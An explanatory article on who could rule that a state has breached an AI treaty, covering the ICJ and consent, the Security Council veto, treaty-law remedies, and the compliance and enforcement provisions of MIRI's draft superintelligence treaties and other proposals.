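# Who rules on breaches of an AI treaty: councils, inspectorates and the lack of a compulsory international court

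## Who can rule that a state has broken a treaty

An AI treaty is an agreement between states that limits how they, and the companies on their territory, develop artificial intelligence. It might cap the computing power used to train a model, or require states to declare their large data centres. No such treaty is in force, though researchers have published several drafts. If one state accused another of a breach and the accused state denied it, somebody would have to decide who was right, as already happens with treaties on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, aviation and trade.

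Within a country, a court can rule on whether the law was broken even if the accused doesn't agree to appear. No body has that general power over states, so treaties have given the task to other institutions. Some are councils, in which a limited number of states decide by vote or consensus. Others are inspectorates, the professional staff of a treaty organisation who visit sites, analyse evidence and report. Trade and environmental treaties often use panels of experts, and Washington and Moscow have used joint commissions with no third party.

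### The International Court of Justice and consent

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague, the main judicial organ of the United Nations, has heard disputes between states since 1946. The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect its 15 judges for nine-year terms. All 193 UN members are parties to its Statute, the treaty that governs it. The court's judgments are final and binding on the states in the case.

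The Court cannot compel a state to appear. No court or tribunal can take a dispute between states unless every party has validly consented, according to ELAC (2023), an Oxford institute that studies the ethics and law of armed conflict. Joining the Statute does not count as consent. A handbook by the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) and several other governments says a state can consent through a special agreement, a clause in a treaty, or a general declaration.

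A special agreement is a short treaty in which two states already in a dispute define the question and send it to the Court. Hungary and Slovakia signed one in 1993 over a dam project on the Danube. This works when both governments prefer a ruling to a continuing dispute, but a government that has secretly exceeded an arms limit does not want a ruling. A state can also file first and hope the other side accepts. Vanuatu tried this in September 2026 in a dispute with France over two uninhabited islands. According to Reuters' *Vanuatu tries to take island dispute with France to UN’s top court*, the Court announced it would do nothing "unless and until France consents".

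With a treaty clause, states consent when they join the treaty, before anyone accuses them of a breach. Over 300 treaties give the Court jurisdiction over disputes about their application, according to The Jerusalem Post's *What is the International Court of Justice?*, and the Genocide Convention of 1948 is one of them. Myanmar has never made a general declaration accepting the Court, but Gambia could sue it in November 2019 because both had joined that convention. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the judges ruled, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide against its Rohingya minority, events with which Gambia had no direct connection.

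The drafters of an AI treaty could copy such a clause, which would let any party sue any other. But states often join a treaty and refuse its court clause. When the United States ratified the Genocide Convention in 1988, it attached the condition that each case against it would need its specific consent, and China rejected the clause outright. A treaty can forbid such reservations, but then a government that dislikes the clause may stay out, and an AI treaty without the United States or China would not limit much.

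The Court is also slow. It did not reject Myanmar's objections to its jurisdiction until July 2022, as Outlook India's *Rohingya Genocide Verdict* recounts, and it heard the merits only in January 2026. The case took seven years from filing to judgment, while the training run of a large AI model takes months. The judges can issue binding interim orders much faster. In March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they ordered Russia to suspend its military operations. Russia did not comply, and that case still has no final judgment.

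A state that makes a general declaration under Article 36(2) of the Statute accepts in advance the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes with any other state that has done the same. Karsu (2026), in *Iceland Recognizes ICJ’s Compulsory Jurisdiction*, counts 75 states with a declaration after Iceland made one in February 2026, which is fewer than two in five UN members.

Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom has a declaration in force. The official United Nations list, *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, shows France and the United States in brackets, which mark declarations that have ended, and does not include China or Russia. France ended its declaration in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand sued it over nuclear tests in the Pacific.

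Even a declaration in force may cover less than it seems to. Botswana's, for example, allows the government to add new exceptions at any time with immediate effect (Centre for International Law, *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, 2019). Germany narrowed its declaration in October 2025 in response to Nicaragua's case against it over Gaza, a step that *Necessitated Negotiations* (Marquardt, 2026) attributes to expediency.

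The British declaration has the most instructive history for arms control. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had once tested nuclear weapons, tried to sue all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to pursue disarmament. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because the other six states had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the judges dismissed those three cases too, ruling that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed. In the British case they split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided it. A few months later Britain amended its declaration, which now excludes disputes about nuclear weapons unless the four other nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty also consent and take part. A British government could add a similar exception for AI.

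UN bodies such as the General Assembly can also ask the Court for an advisory opinion on a legal question, which the Court can give without the consent of the states concerned. The opinion is influential but not binding.

### Nicaragua v. United States

In the best-known case of a great power losing at the Court, Nicaragua sued the United States on 9 April 1984 for mining its harbours and for arming and training the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government.

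The United States had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction in 1946. Three days before Nicaragua filed, it notified the UN that its acceptance no longer covered disputes with Central American states. The ICJ (1984) held that this came too late, because the American declaration required six months' notice. The United States also argued that Nicaragua had never properly accepted compulsory jurisdiction, because it had apparently never completed the ratification of its 1929 declaration, made for the Court's predecessor. The judges still treated that declaration as valid. In January 1985 the United States withdrew from the proceedings, and that October it gave notice to end its own declaration.

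The case continued without the United States. The Statute allows the Court to proceed in a party's absence if the judges satisfy themselves that the claim is well founded in fact and in law. The ICJ gave judgment on 27 June 1986 and announced it in a communiqué, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). By twelve votes to three, the judges rejected the American plea of collective self-defence. They found that the United States had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua's affairs and used force against it, and that it owed reparation.

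The American declaration excluded disputes under a multilateral treaty unless every treaty party that the decision would affect was also before the Court. The judges decided by eleven votes to four that they had to apply this reservation, according to the summary in the ICJ's *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, so they could not rule under the UN Charter. They instead applied customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as law, which prohibits force and intervention in much the same way as the Charter. Customary law would contain no equivalent of a treaty's cap on AI training. The judges observed that no rule limits a state's armaments except the rules that the state has accepted, and the same is true of its computing power. A reservation of this kind could therefore remove an AI treaty from the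 Court's reach and leave the judges no other law to apply.

Nicaragua then tried to have the judgment enforced. Article 94 of the UN Charter requires every member to comply with the Court's judgment in any case to which it is a party. If the losing state does not comply, the winner may turn to the Security Council, which "may, if it deems necessary", recommend or order measures. The United States vetoed two draft resolutions, in July and October 1986. The October draft (*S/18428*) called for full and immediate compliance with the judgment. Eleven of the 15 members supported it, while France, Thailand and Britain abstained. The General Assembly passed a similar call in November by 94 votes to 3, but it cannot order a state to comply. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, on better terms with Washington, dropped the claim for reparation before the Court had fixed an amount.

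The judgment publicly settled which state had broken the law, and courts and governments still rely on its account of the rules on the use of force. But the United States paid nothing, and no one could make it pay.

### The Security Council and the veto

The Security Council has the strongest legal powers of any international body. Once it determines that a situation threatens the peace, it can order sanctions or authorise military force, and its decisions bind all UN members. A decision on substance needs nine votes out of 15 and no vote against from a permanent member. The UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) explains that a permanent member's vote against counts as a veto only if the draft would otherwise have had enough votes to pass.

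The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on decisions about the peaceful settlement of disputes under Chapter VI and a related article on regional arrangements. The rule does not cover Article 94 or the articles on sanctions and force, which are in other chapters. The United States could therefore lawfully vote on whether it had to obey a judgment against itself.

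Permanent members protect their partners as well. After the Myanmar judgment, the Council scheduled a private meeting for 7 December 2026, but an International Crisis Group analyst quoted in the Associated Press' *Rights groups urge sanctions after top UN court finds Myanmar committed genocide* expected China and Russia to block any action. Vetoes only partly explain the Council's thin record with the Court. Security Council Report (2016), a study by a research organisation in New York, found that the Council had rarely used its Charter powers involving the Court, such as requesting advisory opinions.

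Even without the veto, the Council would be a poor substitute for a judge. It decides whether something threatens the peace, so it may find a threat where no state has broken a treaty, or decline to act where one plainly has. It does not have to give anyone a hearing or reasons for its decision.

### When nobody rules

If the accused state has not consented to any court and the Security Council is deadlocked, international law does not forbid other states from reacting. An arbitral tribunal in a 1978 air traffic dispute between the United States and France described the default: "each State establishes for itself its legal situation vis-à-vis other States". A government decides for itself whether there has been a breach and acts on that judgment at its own risk. It can use two legal tools.

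One is to suspend or end the treaty. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the general treaty about treaties, permits this only for a material breach. That means either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. A late report on a data centre would hardly qualify, and a secret training run far over the limit almost certainly would. Who may act depends on the type of treaty:

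- If the treaty has two parties, the injured one may suspend or terminate it, in whole or in part.
- If it has many parties, the others may do so by unanimous agreement, either towards the violator alone or among all of them.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any other party may suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes the position of every party. The drafters of the Convention had disarmament treaties in mind here, since a state that keeps its promise while a rival rearms is in danger whoever the rival's target is. A cap on AI development would probably fall under the same rule.

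Under the Vienna Convention, a state that wants to suspend or end a treaty over a breach must notify the other parties in writing and, except in cases of special urgency, wait three months for objections. If another party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one after a year, either side can start conciliation, which ends in a non-binding report. The United States and France are not parties to the convention, but lawyers widely accept that much of Article 60 reflects customary law and applies to them anyway.

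The deeper problem with Article 60 is that its remedy for one breach is to let other states do the same thing, because a state that suspends an AI treaty is free to train whatever it likes. That prospect may deter a government that fears a race, but it does nothing to restore the limit.

A state may respond to another state's breach with a countermeasure, which leaves the treaty in force. A countermeasure is an act, short of force, that would normally be unlawful, such as freezing assets that an agreement protects or withholding promised trade benefits. A state may use one only to make the other state comply, not to punish it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in its articles on state responsibility (2001). The state must first call on the violator to comply and, except in urgent cases, give notice and offer to negotiate. The measure must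 be proportionate to the injury and as far as possible reversible, it must not breach fundamental human rights, and it must end when the violator complies.

Only an injured state clearly has the right to take countermeasures. In the Nicaragua case, the judges held that if Nicaragua had supplied rebels in El Salvador, the states it harmed could have responded with proportionate countermeasures, but a third state such as the United States could not. The International Law Commission later left the position of third states open. That uncertainty may matter little for AI limits, because the Commission treats every party as injured when a breach radically changes the position of all of them, and it gave disarmament as the standard example.

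Both tools rest on the reacting state's own judgement, which can be wrong, as the Danube dispute shows. Hungary stopped work on the joint dam project in 1989, citing environmental dangers, and declared the treaty terminated in May 1992. Czechoslovakia went ahead alone and diverted most of the river that October. Each government was sure the other had broken the treaty. In 1997 the ICJ ruled that both had acted unlawfully. Hungary had no right to abandon the works, and its termination was premature because Czechoslovakia had not yet diverted the water. The diversion was not a lawful countermeasure because it was disproportionate. The Court also held that the treaty was still in force. The case reached the Court by special agreement, without which each side could have gone on believing that the other was at fault.

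### What makes a body quasi-judicial

Lawyers use the term "quasi-judicial" for a large group of bodies that fall between a court that needs consent and states that judge for themselves. The term comes from domestic law, where it described officials who decided individual cases without being judges. A British inquiry, the Committee on Ministers' Powers (1932), defined it fairly exactly. In a judicial decision, the parties present their case, and the judge establishes the facts from evidence, hears legal argument, and decides the matter by applying the law. A quasi-judicial decision includes the first two steps and perhaps the third, but the minister then makes a policy choice instead of applying the law.

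International lawyers tend to use a different test for what counts as a judicial body. Cesare Romano, in *The Proliferation of International Judicial Bodies* (1999), counted a body as judicial if it was permanent, rested on an international legal instrument, applied international law, followed procedural rules set before the case arose, and produced binding decisions. Bodies that do similar work but cannot issue binding decisions are classed as quasi-judicial. The UN Human Rights Committee, whose independent experts consider complaints against states, described itself in roughly these terms in 2008, saying that it is not a court but reaches its views in a judicial spirit.

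In one tradition the weakness is free political choice, and in the other it is a lack of binding force. A treaty body can have either or both, so a broad definition is the most useful. A quasi-judicial body is one that is not a court but applies treaty rules to facts and decides whether a state has complied. Five tests help to measure how close such a body comes to being a court.

- Fixed rules: the body decides by treaty provisions that existed before the dispute, and its members may not simply vote for the outcome that suits them.
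- A hearing. The accused state learns what the evidence is and can answer it before the decision.
- Reasons, in writing, that connect the evidence to the rule. Without them, nobody outside can tell a legal finding from a diplomatic bargain.
- Independence: members sit as individuals and take no instructions. Government delegates on a council fail this test almost by definition, even when they vote honestly.
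- Legal effect, which can fall well short of a binding judgment. A finding may suspend a state's voting rights, oblige the body to report the matter to the Security Council, or open the way to an appeal.

The ICJ passes all five tests, and the Security Council passes only the last. Most bodies that rule on treaty breaches fall in between. The council of the UN's civil aviation agency is an unusual example because government representatives decide its cases, yet the losing state can appeal to the ICJ.

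### Facts, ruling and consequence

Deciding on a breach involves three separate acts: establishing the facts, ruling on whether they amount to a breach, and deciding what follows. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ did the first two and the Security Council failed to do the third. Under nuclear safeguards, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency gather the facts, the agency's Board of Governors rules on compliance, and the consequences are largely up to the Security Council. The draft AI treaties divide these tasks in several ways.

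Establishing the facts, interpreting the treaty and choosing a response require different skills and can go wrong in different ways. Whether a data centre ran a given number of chips for four months is a technical question, and the main obstacles are access and the standard of proof, meaning how sure a body must be before it states that something happened. In the Myanmar case, the judges would infer an intent to destroy the Rohingya only if it was "the only reasonable inference" from the evidence, and six of them were not persuaded. Whether those four months count as "training" under the treaty, if the operator calls them testing, is a question of interpretation, which needs lawyers more than engineers. How to respond to a breach is a political question, since sanctions also harm the states that impose them.

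A veto can apply at any of the three stages, and it does the most harm at the first. A state that can keep inspectors out also prevents a ruling, whereas a state that can block only sanctions may still face a public finding against it. A similar problem arises when the same delegates control every stage, because a government that does not want to impose sanctions on a partner can easily avoid the question by voting that the facts are unclear.

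## What the draft AI treaties say about breaches

Governments called repeatedly in 2026 for an international institution to oversee AI, but by early December they had not created one with the power to rule on a breach. The detailed proposals about breaches come from researchers. The fullest is by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to stop the race to build superintelligence. Its two versions differ greatly on who would rule on a breach.

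### Where governments stood in late 2026

The first binding treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It opened for signature in September 2024 and needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. Parties promise to keep the use of AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not limit how capable an AI system may be, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. If two parties disagree about what it means, they must seek a settlement through negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. The conference of the parties can help them reach a friendly settlement but cannot impose one.

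The UN's own AI bodies are even less like a tribunal. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms Promoting International Cooperation* explains that the General Assembly has created a scientific panel, which assesses research, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where states and others discuss policy. Neither has the job of investigating what a particular government has done.

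On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, made a more ambitious demand. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which carried the names of 22 leaders, asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison overstates the proposed institution's powers, because the IAEA's board can find a state in non-compliance, while the new institution could help check facts and call a meeting but would not be responsible for deciding whether a state was in breach.

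The appeal is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at launch (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Two months later, 32 states and the European Commission had signed (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

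In a June 2026 post reported by Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for an international organisation that would make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". The next month, staff from several competing AI companies asked the US government to support international tools for pacing development, according to Fortune (2026). A body that can coordinate a slowdown also needs a way to decide whether everyone has slowed down.

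On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France announced the Paris Call, in which governments and AI companies support independent evaluations and better reporting of incidents. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the official communiqué contained no timetable or system of sanctions. Two weeks later Macron suggested a kind of penalty, arguing that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to get access to markets (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). Each government would then judge for itself which companies had kept to the principles.

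In a video address to a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, asked states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. He wanted it "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Such oversight could include a body that rules on breaches, but three days earlier his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had told reporters, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation." According to Global Issues, which reported the remarks, Gill described it as a framework that countries could use to build their own safety systems.

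The Berliner Zeitung article *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing at Bridgetown. The two governments have dealt with each other directly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, but did not say which. An incident channel can convey facts quickly, but neither government can use it to establish that the other is lying.

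Chinese Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its intended seat. Chinese officials presented it as a place to coordinate rules and spread the benefits of AI to developing countries. Neither role involves inspecting members or ruling against them.

Autonomous weapons are the one area of AI in which states have spent years discussing binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that the latest round ended in Geneva on 21 November with an agreement to keep talking until 2028, but no commitment that the result would be binding. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weak result. The talks take place under a convention that decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement. The newer of MIRI's two draft treaties would also use consensus, in its case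 to decide whether somebody had broken the rules.

### MIRI's two drafts

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with anything like present methods. A draft treaty on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-seat council. In November four MIRI researchers published a reworked version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It kept most of the articles but gave the council to the United States and China.

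Both versions contain the same limits. They measure a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations by a computer:

- No one may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- No one may put more than 10²³ FLOP into further training of an existing model.
- Governments must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and accept monitoring of them.
- Any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must stand in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025.

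These limits are low. By 2025, about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the cap, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict that with confidence before training it. They also argue that numerical caps avoid disputes over what qualitative language means. This helps a body that has to rule on breaches, because it can count operations and compare the total with the cap. However, the head of the technical staff may change the thresholds at once if waiting would create a security risk, and the change lasts 30 days without the council's approval. A run could therefore be lawful when it starts and unlawful a week later, and neither text contains a rule for that case.

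The chip limit also leaves a gap. At full theoretical speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the drafters consider it safe to leave clusters of that size unmonitored. But the same chips could pass the 10²³ limit on further training in about ten weeks at that speed, or perhaps five months at realistic speeds. A state could therefore break the further-training limit on uninspected chips, and proof would have to come from an informer or an intelligence service.

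The definitions provide that AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The accuser under either MIRI draft would only have to prove that the training run took place, not the intent behind it, whereas Gambia had to prove intent in the Myanmar case. That makes a ruling much easier to reach, but it also puts a government whose company went slightly over the limit by mistake in the same position as one that tried to build a superintelligence.

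The versions differ mainly in who decides.

| | Book version (September 2025) | US–China version (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected for two-year terms | The United States and China, which may admit others |
| Vote to approve a challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Vote to find a violation | Majority | Consensus |
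| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | May start if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend that time | Needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Who sees the monitoring data | The agency, which informs all parties only if it finds a violation | The United States and China see everything |
| Amendments | Any single party can block them | The council can adopt them alone |

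In the book version, the five permanent members have guaranteed seats but no veto, so the United States or China could lose a vote about its own conduct, which neither can do in the Security Council. A finding requires "a majority", but the text doesn't specify whether that means a majority of all 15 members or of those present. Since ten members make a quorum, a finding could need eight votes or as few as six.

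Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council because an agreement would achieve little without both the United States and China, and because two members can change the rules faster than a large council as the technology develops. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They expect both governments to insist on checking compliance themselves, so they give each a separate verification effort run by its own intelligence services. The technical staff must hand over everything to both efforts unfiltered. Scher and colleagues leave open which other states might negotiate a seat.

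This version would disadvantage other countries. They would accept the same limits and inspections as the two leaders, which could rewrite the treaty without their agreement. The two leaders would also judge any government accused of a breach, though it had no part in choosing them, and they could use a veto to protect themselves. Scher and colleagues think nearly all states would still join because of American and Chinese influence, the promise of security and access to AI infrastructure, and, if necessary, the threat of sanctions. They suggest that Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections by special arrangement without becoming a party, as it does for nuclear safeguards. But the article on disputes covers only complaints by one party about another, so it would not cover complaints by or about Taiwan.

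### Article X: finding out what happened

Article X combines three sources of evidence, including state intelligence and whistleblowers. Parties may not obstruct the satellites, signal interception and other intelligence methods that states use, or defeat them by deliberate concealment. Parties must also protect whistleblowers from dismissal, prosecution and violence, and offer them and their families asylum. Punishing a whistleblower would itself be a violation for the council to consider. Scher and colleagues put much weight on whistleblowers because spies might not get inside a military facility, while the engineers who work there might be worried about superintelligence themselves.

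The third source is the challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. It would go as follows:

1. A party asks for an inspection, or the technical staff's analysis of incoming intelligence points to a site. There must be "credible information" about dangerous AI activities.
2. The council approves the inspection, asks for more information, or drops the matter.
3. Once the council calls for an inspection, the state has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Meanwhile others may watch the site, and officials may search people and vehicles that leave it.
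4. The inspectors go in. Both the state under inspection and the state that asked for the visit must have accepted them, normally from lists drawn up beforehand.
5. They report to the council only what bears on the treaty, to protect commercial and military secrets.

No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year, unless the council changes that number.

Scher and colleagues model their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse its voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it, whereas in the MIRI drafts it needs approval first. The change matters most in the US–China version, where either country could stop an inspection of its own data centres. The separate verification efforts are meant to make up for that, but satellites and informers are a weak substitute for inspectors who can examine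 the machines.

The drafters may have had good reason to make inspections harder to start. A data centre may hold more sensitive secrets than a chemical plant, including military files, the private data of millions of users, and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) worth billions of dollars. A rival could make a false accusation to see them, and the limit of 20 visits, the agreed inspectors and the restricted reports reduce that danger.

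### Article XI: the council's ruling

A party that suspects another of a breach notifies that government and sends the complaint to the council and the head of the technical staff. The accused government must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for clarification. If Anyone Builds It explains that the drafters halved this limit because digital developments spread quickly, and adds that even five days may be too long.

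If the answer does not satisfy the accuser, it may ask the council to help in "adjudicating and clarifying the concern", and may request a challenge inspection at the same time. The council shares relevant information that it holds. It can also have the technical staff gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. If it then determines that there was a violation, it can do four things:

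- require more monitoring or tighter restrictions on AI activities;
- require the state to give up AI hardware;
- call for sanctions;
- recommend that parties take "Protective Actions", which can include military force.

The first two are orders, while the last two leave the decision to other governments. The power to take away hardware would be unusually strong for a treaty council. It is also well chosen, because a state without chips cannot repeat the offence. But the council could not collect the chips if the state refused to hand them over.

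By the five tests of a quasi-judicial body, the article does well on fixed rules and legal effect, apart from the shifting thresholds. The accused can explain itself but has no right to see all the evidence or attend the closed sessions. The council's members are governments, and it does not have to give reasons. The text sets no standard of proof. It also does not require the accused to abstain, so a state with a council seat could vote on its own case.

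Scher and colleagues say they want a process fast enough that parties will wait for a ruling before they resort to force. But the deadlines apply only to the accused state. The council can take as long as it likes, and there is no provision for deadlock. MIRI writes that the council "may serve as a neutral arbitrator", but it is hard to see how a council of two could be neutral when one of its members is the accused.

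Some of these gaps come from what the drafters chose to copy from the Chemical Weapons Convention. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions that the convention encourages states to take suitable disputes to the ICJ, but neither MIRI draft includes that option. The commentary also says the chemical weapons council can recommend collective measures against a violator. The convention gives that power to the conference of all parties, so one body investigates a case and another decides on the response. The book version has a conference that would "consider compliance matters" from the council, but the council could already have imposed its measures by then. The US–China version has no conference, and the same two governments would approve the inspection, make the ruling and choose the response.

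### Article XII: Protective Actions

A Protective Action is a coercive measure to stop a state or anyone else from developing superintelligence. It may be a cyberattack on an AI project, the seizure of chips, or a military strike on a data centre. The article allows it only as a last resort. Except in emergencies, states should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and must limit harm to civilians where practical. The state that carries it out must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not use the action to take territory or change a government.

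Article XII lets any party act without a prior ruling if it has "credible evidence" that somebody is developing superintelligence, or is about to, in breach of the main articles. The council reviews the action afterwards. Each state therefore judges for itself whether there was a breach, which the rest of the treaty is meant to avoid, and it may use force, which the rules on countermeasures exclude. In the US–China version, the review would also do little to restrain the two strongest parties, because each could block a finding against itself.

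The other parties also promise not to retaliate against a Protective Action that meets the conditions, and not to treat it as aggression. But the target would dispute that the action met them, and a government that believed it had been bombed by mistake would be unlikely to wait for the council's review before responding.

A state that refused an inspection would violate Article X, but refusal is not on the list of breaches that justify a Protective Action. Other states could respond with force only if they took the refusal, together with other evidence, as a sign of forbidden development.

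The legal basis for Article XII is doubtful. The text relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments claim a right to strike first when an attack is imminent, but training a model is not an attack, and the danger from it may be years away and uncertain. The Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. Article XII extends to countries that never joined, but a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that is not party to it.

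Scher and colleagues answer that states will use force anyway if they believe their survival is at stake, and that "no agreement can prevent" this. Similar treaties don't mention the possibility, but Scher and colleagues would rather state it, because a clear threat deters better and a written rule can set conditions and limits. Their precedents include Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iranian centrifuges, and the two countries' air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases support the claim that powerful states act on their own judgement, but no treaty body had authorised them, so they are poor evidence that a clause like Article XII would limit such action.

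A state that wants to leave the treaty must give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, remove its large chip clusters from its territory or make them permanently unusable. It can still face Protective Actions after it leaves. The drafters had in mind North Korea, which withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

The drafters present their proposals as provisional. On If Anyone Builds It they write that they are not policymakers and are "not well-versed in international law", and that many of their numbers are guesses. They expect states to spread the contents over several treaties. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist, and that the limits would weaken as methods improve, since the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen each year to about a third of what it was the year before.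 For that reason they propose banning much AI research, but the council would find it harder to decide whether a mathematician's paper "would improve model capabilities" than to count computing operations.

MIRI expects governments to adopt the agreement in stages. In its proposed sequence, the United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and begin tracking their own chips. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate binding limits and test ways to verify them only after that. The incident channel that Washington announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second step. On this path, the two governments would spend years exchanging information before they had any procedure for ruling on it.

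### Other answers to who should rule

Most other proposals cover breaches in less detail. In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty with a global cap on computing power for training. Its parties would commit to negotiating an international agency to enforce the cap, and who rules on breaches would be decided in those negotiations. Leaving such questions for later is a common way to get a treaty signed, but the cap would take effect before anyone had the authority to rule that a state had exceeded it.

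The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025, would have technical experts decide whether a model is too dangerous to develop further. Developers using more than a certain amount of computing power would have to undergo audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk were unacceptable. Whether a government had hidden a training run from the institutes is a separate question, and an institute would be in a difficult position if its own government were accused.

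The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention in 2024. States would first agree on general aims and institutions, including a mechanism for adjudicating disputes, and add detailed rules in later protocols. The 1985 ozone convention worked similarly, and the Montreal Protocol set the actual limits two years later. The adjudicators would have little to decide until the protocols existed, but states might accept their authority more readily before knowing which cases would come up.

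*A Narrow Path*, a plan that Miotti and several co-authors published in 2024, comes closest to proposing a court. It includes an International AI Tribunal, separate from the commission that would set and supervise the limits, so the same delegates would not control every stage of a case. The tribunal would still depend on states consenting to its jurisdiction by joining, and a government that refuses the ICJ's jurisdiction over genocide may well refuse the tribunal's too. The tribunal would also need an inspectorate able to bring it evidence.

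*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify whether each country's regulation of AI meets a common standard. Participating states would ban imports of goods that involve AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export AI hardware to them. A country could lose its certificate because its regulator was too weak to notice violations, even if nobody could prove that a particular training run had taken place. Customs officers and export licensing offices would act on the organisation's decision under their own national laws, so it would not need to punish anyone itself. The scheme would work better for careless governments than for a government that runs a secret project itself and keeps a respectable regulator for show.

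## The IAEA Board of Governors and findings of non-compliance

The IAEA, which Norway takes as its model for an AI institution, checks whether states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Findlay (2015) judged in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* that the agency had more experience with breaches than all other multilateral arms control bodies combined. That experience came from only eight states.

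The IAEA's main inspection work comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. All parties except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards, the agency's system of accounting and inspection. Each of these non-nuclear-weapon states signs its own safeguards agreement with the IAEA, based on a 1972 model text called INFCIRC/153.

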